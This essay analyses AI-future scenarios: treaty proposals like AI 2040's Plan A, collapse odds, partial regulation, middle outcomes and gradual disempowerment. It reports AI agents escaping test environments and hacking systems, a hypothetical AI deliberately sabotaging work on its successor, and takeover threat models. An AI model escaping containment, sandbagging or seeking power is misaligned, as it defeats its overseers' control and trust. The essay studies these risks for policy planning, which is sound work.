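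In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the scenario explains in detail how the parties would watch each other and how they would destroy each other's data centres, but says little about how they would settle a dispute before it reached that point. The critic asked whether the plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Under the deal, the parties prohibit a training practice if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. The critic contrasted this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is supposed to produce results that raw power would not.

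One of the authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt something better, but argued that transparency backed by the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. The critic answered that leaders would be trading a vague danger for a definite one, since a rival could now cripple their economy for reasons unrelated to AI. The critic added that radar can detect a nuclear launch, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a verdict from a panel of experts known for disagreeing.

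AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for a related doctrine, in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The critic is more convincing in this exchange. If a treaty has no way to settle disputes, a scenario writer can only end the story in harmony or destruction. Most real agreements spend years between the two, with disputed inspections, suspended clauses and side payments.

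The critic also doubted that China would feel far enough behind to accept such an invasive arrangement. The author conceded that if China were catching up, the case for expecting it to agree would be significantly weaker, but noted that the United States would then have more reason to want an agreement. The scenario therefore requires the United States to be clearly ahead and willing to give up its lead. Raschka's figures for released models put that lead at only about three months in December 2026.

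The third objection was about privacy, because the scenario's monitors can read most of what passes through the world's AI systems. By the critic's account, the plan would eventually allow the equivalent of a hundred billion top-end chips to run AI with no guarantee that the operator deletes users' conversations, but only a hundred thousand, about one in a million, with a full guarantee. The author thought surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, but accepted that the plan would still work fairly well with far more private use and without its ban on powerful open-weight models. A writer could therefore loosen the limits on private use and drop the ban while keeping the deal, though this would change the treaty's politics.

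Some American analysts reject any deal because they expect China to break it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours international controls on AI partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make American companies comply. *AI 2040* proposes auditors inside the data centres because of the same suspicion. The argument is much stronger against a treaty that relies on self-reporting than against one with verification, but it leaves open whether verification good enough for both sides can exist. Friedman doubts that it can, because the scenario allows about three years to get from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement, and according to the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

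Mowshowitz offered the best defence of the political premise by pointing to the Covid pandemic, when governments confined people to their homes and handed out trillions in cash. Almost nobody in January 2020 would have thought either possible, and a plan written beforehand would have been useful to those governments. This is a good argument for designing treaties that nobody will yet sign, but it doesn't show which treaty a frightened government would choose. In an emergency, that might be a quick bargain between two leaders with none of the mechanisms in *AI 2040*.

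### How long a deal might last

Friedman reports a striking figure from the AI Futures Project's own analysis: a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance of failure *h* follows from the 52 percent chance of lasting the decade:

(1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.52, so *h* = 1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 0.063

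That is about 6.3 percent a year. The chance that the deal is still intact after five years is 0.52^(1/2), or about 72 percent, and after twenty years it is 0.52², or about 27 percent.

Two past agreements help illustrate these odds. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. With a 6.3 percent chance of failing each year, a deal has about a 46 percent chance of lasting twelve years, as New START did before the suspension. The Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018. A deal with *AI 2040*'s estimated odds would fail that early about 14 percent of the time. Neither outcome would be surprising at those odds, and two cases are too few to show whether 48 percent is too high or too low.

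The Iran deal is the more worrying of the two for anyone who relies on inspections, because a new American president withdrew from it while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in an agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. A deal struck in 2029 would have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036.

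The risk is therefore unlikely to be the same every year. The patterns below all give the treaty a 52 percent chance of lasting ten years, but they give it quite different chances of lasting five.

| Yearly chance of failure | Intact after 5 years | Intact after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% throughout | 72% | 52% |
| 15% for two years, then 4.0% | 64% | 52% |
| 3% for five years, then 9.5% | 86% | 52% |

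The third pattern looks best for the first five years but could be the most dangerous, because more of its failures come late. In *AI 2040*, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal holds software back. Forethought uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an uncontrolled takeoff about five times as fast. By that estimate, a takeoff would be 25 times as fast (5²) after the first hundredfold increase and 625 times as fast (5⁴) after the second. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. More companies and countries would also have the means to start one.

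Whether this makes the deal a bad bet depends on what would have happened otherwise. As Forethought points out, someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain without a deal loses little if a failed deal makes takeoff faster. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent, and that a shortage of computing power would have prevented a fast takeoff, could find a failed treaty much worse than none.

The threat of mutual destruction should prevent this, but Forethought doubts that a government would carry it out. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when nobody strikes, the scenario's version works only if the injured side will strike, knowing that it will lose its own data centres too. Suppose America breaks the deal in 2040, when it has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20. If both sides then destroy everything within reach, only the hardware they stored before the deal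 will remain, and America has 80 percent of that and China 8. By retaliating, China would go from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. To do so, its leaders would have to fear an uncontrolled takeoff more than losing the race, and they would have to decide within days.

They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Forethought thinks these would make up most of the physical economy by then. Enforcing the treaty as written could therefore leave both superpowers far poorer, with AI set back by years and nobody in control of the world. A set of scenarios that codes treaties as present or absent can easily leave out this ending, which isn't extinction, dominance or a stable agreement.

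Forethought leans towards a different design that limits chips and factories first and lets software advance slowly. A country that broke such a deal would have less hardware to exploit. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, so the design makes it easier to benefit from cheating. Forethought would still limit hardware first, because governments can add data centres later far more easily than they can agree to demolish them. If a halt like MIRI's failed, it might leave countries even less to exploit, provided they had also stopped accumulating chips.

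The 48 percent figure combines collapse with serious impairment, which can lead to very different futures. New START was impaired for three years before it expired. An AI agreement might continue for a decade with inspectors shut out of military sites, or with one side a year late in its declarations. Scenario writers should separate collapse from impairment, even if they can only guess how the 48 percent divides.

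### Agreements that count as no treaty

As of late 2026, no agreement meets the Centre for Future Generations' definition, but several partial arrangements exist, and they fall short in different ways.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In Wan and colleagues' terms, the Paris Call is closer to consultation than to inspection. Most scenario treaties have only governments as members, but here some of the leading developers made commitments that their own government did not.

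The European Union has much stronger powers over a narrower area. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, without either government's consent. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can regulate the models that companies sell but not those they use privately to speed up their own research, where a takeoff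 would begin.

A third kind of arrangement would be a domestic law in the leading country. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it regulates.

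A single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the visible American lead if Chinese developers kept working. Repeated waits would put pressure on Washington to either seek a matching commitment from Beijing or abandon the rule. A domestic law might therefore be a step towards a treaty, or it might be abandoned after one model generation. Scenarios that differ only in whether a treaty exists leave out both possibilities.

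These arrangements can also coexist. European inspections, shared incident reports and an American law on training would together put most leading developers outside China under serious regulation without a treaty. A scenario writer would classify this future the same way as an unregulated race.

The superpowers could reach other partial arrangements. Friedman recommends starting with narrow, reversible obligations: notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities, crisis hotlines and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Plan A would then be a possible but distant endpoint. Wan and colleagues suggest a coalition without the great powers, at least for autonomous weapons. Their model is the campaign against cluster munitions, which began in 2007 after talks under a consensus rule stalled. The participating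 states agreed on a goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and admitted civil society groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since, although Wan and colleagues think users now suffer real damage to their reputations.

Vitalik Buterin proposed a treaty that would stay inactive until certain triggers were met. People who disagree about AI would settle on the triggers in advance, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a super-pandemic, and would become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred within a set time. Sceptics could accept because they expect the triggers never to be met, and people worried about AI could accept because they expect them to be. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make such an agreement and who would honour it,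 since AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little hesitation. By contrast, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text related to the MIRI proposal, opens with the parties' alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that feared only unemployment or a military surprise might support the same limits but refuse to sign a treaty that includes that statement.

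Preparation for any of these agreements can begin without a deal. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government's AI standards centre to lead a consortium with industry that would build and test verification technology. On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Tim Fist said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all come to support having the option of a global slowdown or pause. Their support doesn't commit them to anything. If the verification equipment already exists when a crisis comes, governments could begin inspections within months, whereas the first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

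Ryan Greenblatt, one of *AI 2040*'s authors, argued that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation because verification and strong transparency help a lot by themselves. That is plausible for chip accounting and audits, but much less so for the rapid construction of data centres. According to hardlyworking1's summary of Thomas Larsen's reasoning, building them rapidly is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and both verification and mutual destruction are reliable. If a government built the data centres, the popular half of the plan, but put off the foreign inspectors and the vulnerable sites in Mongolia, the partial agreement would be more dangerous than the full one and possibly more dangerous than none.

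## Checking for outcomes between catastrophe and success

A team can have a good reason to leave all intermediate outcomes, such as a partial treaty, out of its scenarios' endings. If superintelligence gives somebody irreversible control, the future may turn out either very good or very bad, and anything in between would be temporary, even though people can imagine many such outcomes.

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven stories in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions about the future. A reader complained that sorting only bad outcomes hid the soft boundary between takeover and peaceful coexistence. One author agreed that the boundary was blurred but thought the outcomes were probably "pretty bimodal", meaning that they cluster at two extremes, where people either keep control of the future or lose more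 and more of it.

The reader also pointed out that people once expected Standard Oil, AT&T and IBM to end up owning everything, and that competition and innovation usually prevented this. The author replied that AI systems might seek power themselves, which is a specific reason to expect the problem to keep getting worse.

### What the argument needs

The argument for two clusters depends on three conditions. The first is irreversibility, meaning that whoever wins control, whether a government, a company or an AI system, can keep it for good. Otherwise the losers could win some of it back.

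The second is a single deciding event. Suppose instead that people and AI systems compete separately for control of ten areas, such as the courts, the armed forces and the power supply, with even odds in each. The chance that one side wins all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500, so in nearly every future each side would control some areas. Strong links between the areas could have the same effect as a single event, because losing one area would make it harder to hold the others.

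The third condition is that no middle arrangement is stable. This is the hardest to judge, because a middle state can last a long time without being permanent. For example, it might have the same chance every year of turning into one of the extremes, with no return from either.

| Yearly chance of leaving the middle | Still there after 10 years | After 25 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
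| 1% | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 47% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | Almost none |

If worlds between catastrophe and success have any constant chance of reaching one or the other, they eventually will, so the bimodality argument may be right about the very long run and still mislead an official who plans 25 years ahead. What people do in the meantime also affects which extreme they reach. If the 3 percent chance of leaving the middle consists of a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and a 1 percent chance of success, two-thirds of these worlds eventually end in catastrophe. Better policy that reversed the two figures would lower that share to one-third.

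The yearly chance of leaving the middle could also shrink. If it starts at 3 percent and falls by a tenth each year, about 74 percent of worlds never leave. A middle state can therefore last if leaving it gets harder with time, but it is temporary if leaving gets easier.

### Large effects without superintelligence

Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez wrote *A Medium Scenario* (2025) in response to the *AI 2027* team's call for alternative stories. They call a future "low" if new AI has little effect, "high" if superintelligence transforms or destroys the world, and "medium" if AI has large effects without becoming superintelligent.

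In this scenario, AI systems are reliable and can work for long stretches by spring 2027, but their intelligence has almost stopped rising. About 4 percent of people are still smarter than the best models, which is enough to keep humans in charge of AI research. The models can do most other office jobs, and robots later take over manual work. Reported American unemployment reaches 6 percent in the winter of 2026–27, 10 percent in January 2028 and 25 percent by the end of 2029. By then the economy is growing by 20 percent a year and the government pays every adult $1,000 a month.

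By 2035 a third of Americans still nominally have jobs, and perhaps a fifth of those do any real work. Most people spend their days on a social network full of AI-generated videos and companions, and the birth rate is close to 0.1 children per woman. A handful of technology companies hold much of the power. The writers consider this oligarchy stable because the strongest companies already get most of what they want from the government, which still has the nuclear weapons, and the weaker ones could not overthrow anyone.

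Eighteen months after the story was published, AI has already exceeded the story's limit on intelligence, but jobs have changed more slowly than the story predicted. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard questions. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0 percent that same month, so it would have to rise by half within months to match the story's figure for this winter.

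Even with the ceiling, the 2035 ending might be temporary. One reader expected today's language models to level off but thought a different line of research might suddenly produce superintelligence after one, ten or a hundred years. Another suggested that governments could raise unusually intelligent children or simulate larger brains. One of the writers replied that any design might hit the same limit, because high intelligence might take more computing power than anyone could supply. But the supply of computing power grows, so this limit should matter less over time unless each further gain in intelligence requires much more computing power than the last.

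Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues also appeal to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. They argue that if civilisations usually built superintelligence, some would have spread visibly across the galaxy. This is weak support for a permanent outcome between catastrophe and success, because we would also see no sign of aliens if life were extremely rare.

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, gives a more robust account of a middle future, one that doesn't require AI to stop improving. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades while people and organisations remain mostly in control. They reject the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent.

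Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why change would be slow. A new capability has to become a product, then users have to learn to work with it, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits the speed of change. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. A smarter AI cannot remove such obstacles by improving its own design, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. Their view is compatible with this autumn's mathematical proofs and fits the modest unemployment figures well.

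They don't claim the middle state is permanent, and they say they don't know what comes after it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they decline to write a scenario.

In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply, and that if anyone developed and deployed such systems within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.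 Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two teams therefore describe much the same middle state but disagree about whether it will last five or ten years or half a century.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of runaway self-improvement two to ten years away. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, with AI systems repeatedly building better ones. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic falls well short of that, but it makes the shorter estimates more credible than they were in 2025.

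Narayanan and Kapoor warn that averaging the two views to create a middle outcome produces an inconsistent mixture, because the views make different assumptions about what causes what. They add that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. A scenario team would do better to build a normal-technology future from that view's own assumptions and give it an uncertain end date.

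### Limiting or decentralising AI on purpose

Some middle outcomes would come about because people chose them. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on emerging technologies, launched its AI Pathways project with scenarios of two such outcomes. The announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, presents both as plausible futures for 2035 and invites readers to test them, without predicting or endorsing either.

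In the Tool AI future, people build powerful systems with little ability to act on their own and get many of the benefits that others expect from AGI. In the second future, d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many communities and organisations develop technology in parallel, with an emphasis on technology that protects people. Vitalik Buterin was among those interviewed for it.

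Tool AI depends on continued restraint. Once a system is capable enough to be a good tool, a company can give it more freedom to act, and doing so gets cheaper as computing power does. The experts who advised the project seem to have known that the restraint might not last. Nearly all of them preferred Tool AI in the near term, but a project member wrote in the comments on the Foresight Institute launch post that the experts saw it as "mostly interim". They wanted society to learn to live with limited AI first and to keep the option of building AGI later, when society was better prepared.

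By that account, Tool AI is a temporary stage, but a useful one, since it could improve the odds that success follows rather than catastrophe. It has also become harder to reach, because AI companies now sell systems that work as agents, alone or in large teams. A scenario that starts in late 2026 would have to explain why the companies withdrew those products. A commenter on the launch post reported that only one of 39 votes in an informal poll on the same forum had gone to banning AI agents, although the question implied a permanent ban.

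The d/acc future is more stable, because no single company or government could end it by changing its mind. It would still fail, as Buterin accepts, if one actor got very far ahead of everyone else. Even if it worked, people's welfare would be mixed. In the scenario, for example, rich communities could afford backup power for several days, while poorer ones would still suffer whenever the grid failed. The same commenter thought batteries were far too expensive for days of storage, which suggests the gap could be wider than the scenario implies. Such inequality could persist for decades without leading to either catastrophe or success.

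### Losing influence without a takeover

The next kind of middle outcome comes about without anyone choosing it or any AI system plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these institutions cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

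If AI does the work, that dependence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that get their revenue from oil and hardly tax their citizens, and so have less need to listen to them. They also note that human soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, a check that automated forces would weaken. Each company and government still has a reason to hand work and decisions to AI, because those that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.

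They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or even get richer but control a shrinking part of the world. Suppose their income grows by 3 percent a year while the economy grows by 20 percent, the rate in *A Medium Scenario*. After twenty years they earn 1.8 times as much, but their share of the economy is about a twentieth of what it was. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

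Relative disempowerment could last as long as people's incomes kept up with the price of food, housing and energy. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how long that would be. They expect the loss of influence to be effectively irreversible and think it could plausibly lead to extinction, in which case relative disempowerment would be a stage on the way there. But they would count it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fell below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. By that standard, the comfortable, idle Americans of 2035 in *A Medium Scenario* are already close to a bad extreme.

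The theory also shows how the world could reach an extreme without a single deciding event. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of influence in one institution spreads to the others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby governments and shape public opinion. A remedy can also move the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. These links between institutions make it much more likely that all ten contests go the same way.

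A set of scenarios whose only bad AI ending is a sudden takeover may therefore get the ending roughly right but the route to it wrong. Officials who use it would watch for AI systems trying to escape. Kulveit and colleagues would also have them track labour's share of national income, the complexity of new laws and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Labour's share has begun to fall. According to the International Business Times (December 2026), pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of America's gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929. Half is a symbolic line, though, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the fall AI caused.

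### Whether people would let it happen

Kulveit and colleagues' story can read as though people watch their own decline and do little about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection to gradual scenarios in general and describes five groups of social mechanisms that could redirect the trend:

- Interpretation: people act on what they believe about AI, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail.
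- Mobilisation and countermobilisation: people who lose from AI organise against it, and people whose living depends on AI organise to defend it.
- Path dependence and lock-in: early choices become hard to reverse, like the railway gauge that Britain settled by law in 1846.
- Divergence between political systems: the United States, the European Union and China adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.
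- Attachment and reactance: some people bond with AI companions, while others resist AI because they feel it threatens their freedom.

Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. It could happen before any superintelligence exists, because people would be reacting to the expectation of one.

Jedlička's most serious charge, that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, goes too far. They discuss uprisings, soldiers who refuse orders, and institutions that keep one another in check, and they propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and faster democratic processes. They argue that AI will weaken the older safeguards, and Jedlička doesn't refute this. But their reply to the threat of revolt assumes that the government already has AI systems able to predict and suppress unrest. If millions of people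 lose their jobs before it has them, they may revolt while the police and soldiers are still human.

Some of the five mechanisms are more convincing than others. Mobilisation has the best historical support, although Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, was often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to stop AI. Interpretation can have opposite effects, because a belief that superintelligence is near can start an arms race as easily as a protest movement. Attachment has the weakest evidence. Jedlička cites a study in which children quickly bonded with wordless robots at home, but this does not show that people would form a political bloc of "AI-loyalists".

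Divergence between countries matters most for finding middle outcomes, because it allows several to exist at once. Europe might cushion job losses while China controls deployment tightly and America does neither. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to keep their people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least say. The differences would then last only if the cautious countries could coordinate or avoid falling too far behind.

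Jedlička admits that the paper doesn't turn these mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt. Even so, the critique is a good reason to write at least one scenario with a serious backlash. That scenario could end with lasting legal limits on AI, or with a failed uprising that leaves the winners more secure.

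### When people lose control but live well

The bimodality argument is mainly about control, and people can lose control without becoming worse off. In one of the slower scenarios Clarke and Martin describe, originally from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems run companies, police forces and supply chains. They pursue measures such as reported crime and reported life satisfaction, and gradually gain influence until people have lost most of theirs. Clarke and Martin still gave roughly even odds that the systems would leave some people alone. The measures cover so much of life that it would be hard to keep serious harm from showing up in them. One of the two thought something like modern civilisation might even continue.

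Specialists take this story seriously. Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which AI safety and governance researchers estimated how likely different scenarios were, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave this story a probability of 18 percent, slightly more than the 16 percent they gave to the sudden rise of a single superintelligence.

*60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list, adds other versions. "Zoo-keeper AI" has its own goals but keeps some people alive and fairly undisturbed. "Partly aligned AI" spends most of its resources on its own projects, but the small fraction it spends on people is enough for them to live very well. Either could last indefinitely, because nobody would be able to change it. In "Caring Competing AIs", several systems compete and only some of them care about people, so people survive for as long as those systems hold the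 balance of power. This scenario is much more likely than the other two to be a temporary stage.

All three are at the same bad extreme when measured by control, but the way people live in them ranges from captivity to abundance. Whether a team needs one such ending or several depends on what its readers care about. A finance or health ministry would probably want more than one.

People might also share control. The author who expected two clusters conceded that the world could reach a multipolar outcome that is "persistently good" if small fixes keep AI systems behaving well. The third condition of the bimodality argument would then fail, although many people would call this outcome a success.

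Welfare can also differ between groups. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal activists, argues that factory farming could not plausibly persist after transformative AI arrives, because such AI would radically change technology and society. The essay is right to doubt that today's farms would survive unchanged, but a radical change can still help some beings and harm others. A future in which people flourish while animals or digital minds suffer doesn't fit clearly into either catastrophe or success.

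### Seventy-three futures

Adding every middle outcome produces too many scenarios. *60+ Possible Futures* has grown to 73 entries, 22 without AGI and 51 with it, in eight groups. Its compiler offers to add any sufficiently different future with at least a 0.01 percent chance of happening. The list gives no probabilities, and a future with a 0.01 percent chance gets about as much space as one with a 10 percent chance. A ministry testing ten policies against every entry would have to make 730 judgements.

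Many of those judgements would be identical. Two entries differ only in whether the AI that turns everyone into paper clips is conscious. Other entries overlap. "Slow take-off AI" describes a speed, "US Government AI" specifies the winner and "Oracle AI" describes a type of system, so one future could include all three, and the entries' probabilities would not add up to 100 percent.

The list can still miss what is likely to happen. A reader observed that the entries are all stable stereotypes, and expected a mixture instead, with regulatory struggles, economic disruption, close calls and people whom AI affects in very different ways. Most of the entries describe the state the world settles into, with little about what happens before then.

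A team can shorten such a list by merging futures that require the same decisions. For most governments, the eight entries in which AGI kills everyone could become two, one where the AI has the wrong goals and one where a malicious person controls an obedient AI. Middle outcomes require more care, because two of them can look alike but require different policies. A world where nobody can build superintelligence and a world where governments have banned it might be hard to tell apart in 2035, but only the second would need inspectors.

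## Checking which actors are missing

Many AI scenarios include only two parties, the United States and China, and treat each as a single actor. Root (2026) models the contest between them as a game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, studies the same pair. China has a secondary role in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project chose its plans as the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence, so China can accept or refuse an offer, but no plan begins with a decision by the Chinese government, the European Union or a company.

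### Why two players can be enough

The best reason for having two players is that few others can get the computing power. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander argues that the companies that design AI chips and the factories that make them are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Chatham House, a British think tank, expects more countries to become important but agrees that the two superpowers have most of the research, investment, talent and computing power. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, describes a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. More of them expected a binding multilateral agreement to grow out of a deal between Washington and Beijing than out of anything else.

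The other reason is that readers must be able to follow the story. Two actors have one relationship, but seven have 21 (7 × 6 / 2). If a writer gave all 21 equal attention, the minister the story was meant for would soon lose track.

### A checklist of actors

To check which actors it can safely leave out, a team can start by listing everyone who can build, block, fund, steal or regulate advanced AI.

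| Power | Who might have it |
|---|---|
| Build | American and Chinese AI companies, government labs, AI systems that do AI research |
| Block | Taiwan and South Korea, which make advanced chips; the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the machines that print them |
| Fund | Investors, cloud companies, Congress, defence ministries |
| Steal | Intelligence services, criminals, employees |
| Regulate | Washington, Beijing, the European Commission, courts |

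The team then writes down what each actor wants and retells the story with that actor pursuing its goals. An actor belongs in the set if including it changes an ending or makes one much more or less likely. If the actor only adds events on the way to the same ending, it is just extra detail.

The result usually depends on whether the actor can act in time and whether anyone else can overrule or replace it. Nobody can quickly replace the Dutch company, for example, but if it stopped selling its machines, existing chips would keep running. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after AI automates coding, so an embargo at that point would come too late. If the same transition took ten years, an embargo could determine who had enough chips to finish it. A team that assumes a fast takeoff will therefore find few actors worth adding, whatever checklist it uses.

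### Rival companies

In a response to *AI 2027*, the blogger Gatlen asked what had happened to OpenBrain's American rivals. Alexander had already defended having a single leader by arguing that most industries have one, even if only by a few months, and that a few months become a large gap in capability during an intelligence explosion. Gatlen replied that, by the same reasoning, the scenario should have left out the Chinese company DeepCent, which is two months behind but matters in both endings.

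DeepCent has the Chinese government behind it, whereas the American government can absorb an American rival to OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, the President does roughly this by transferring most of the other companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Gatlen doubted any president would get away with it, because Google, Meta and xAI have too much political influence. He also expected rivals to stay close to OpenBrain, because they could learn from its released models, papers and former staff, and because no company can hire all the best researchers.

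The evidence since then supports Gatlen on how close the companies are, because no single American company has a clear lead. If the other companies went to court and delayed the transfer of computing power for six months, DeepCent could overtake the slowed-down OpenBrain, and the hopeful ending would lose the American superintelligence it depends on.

### Rival AI systems

Gatlen also gave the AI systems their own worries. In the race ending, Agent-4 designs its loyal successor, Agent-5, in about a month, although it faces the same alignment problem as its makers. Gatlen put the chance of solving it well enough in a month at 7.4 percent, and the chance that Agent-4 would believe it had done so at 21.3 percent. An Agent-4 with doubts might deliberately do poor work on its own replacement. Gatlen gave a 58.2 percent chance that this would cause a delay of at least three months. The chance of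 a long delay is then:

(1 − 0.213) × 0.582 ≈ 0.46

Gatlen said these numbers came from intuition, so the decimals mean little. More importantly, three months is longer than DeepCent's two-month lag, so an Agent-4 that stalled for that long would fall behind. Gatlen expected it to resume work once a rival threatened to pass it. Distrust between an AI and its successor would therefore give people much more time only if the Chinese system also distrusted its successor.

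Gatlen also thought the American and Chinese systems would struggle to build their joint successor, because the weaker system could not tell whether the stronger one was cheating, and nobody may know how to extract one system's values and combine them with another's. He suggested that they might prefer a lottery to decide which system is deleted. Suppose a fight would give Agent-5 a 40 percent chance of winning and DeepCent's system 10 percent, with a 50 percent chance that both are destroyed. A lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80 percent chance of survival and its rival 20 percent would double both systems' chances. But the loser would have to let itself be deleted, and no stronger party exists to enforce the bargain.

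Which system wins the lottery matters little to the people in the story. The outcome would change much more for them if the bargain failed and both systems were destroyed, because people might then be left in charge of a badly damaged world. Gatlen's 50 percent was only an example, but *AI 2027* has no such ending, and a writer would find it only by treating the two systems as rivals. The AI Futures Project has since published a scenario with several competing AI systems.

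### Factions inside each country

Richard Ngo's second criticism of *AI 2040* was that it treated the race with China as more important than politics at home. He expected AI to cause serious internal disruption in both countries well before superintelligence, and thought this would make both governments cautious.

Ngo expected the main conflict in the United States to be between the political parties. Republicans remember a decade of what they regard as censorship on social media and fear that AI companies will do the same. Democrats worry about the power of technology billionaires such as Elon Musk. More capable AI would intensify both fears, especially if individual companies became associated with one party. He thought the conflict in China would be between the Communist Party and the population. AI could help the Party with surveillance and censorship, but widespread access to it could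 help people express discontent, and Chinese leaders care a great deal about stability.

Ngo argued that domestic issues have usually mattered more to governments than foreign rivalry. Civil rights and the Vietnam War caused upheaval in America at the height of the Cold War, and he thought the country raced hardest in space because that required no wider reorganisation of its economy or culture. The nuclear arms race is an exception, since it continued through all those conflicts, and advanced AI may resemble nuclear weapons more than a moon landing.

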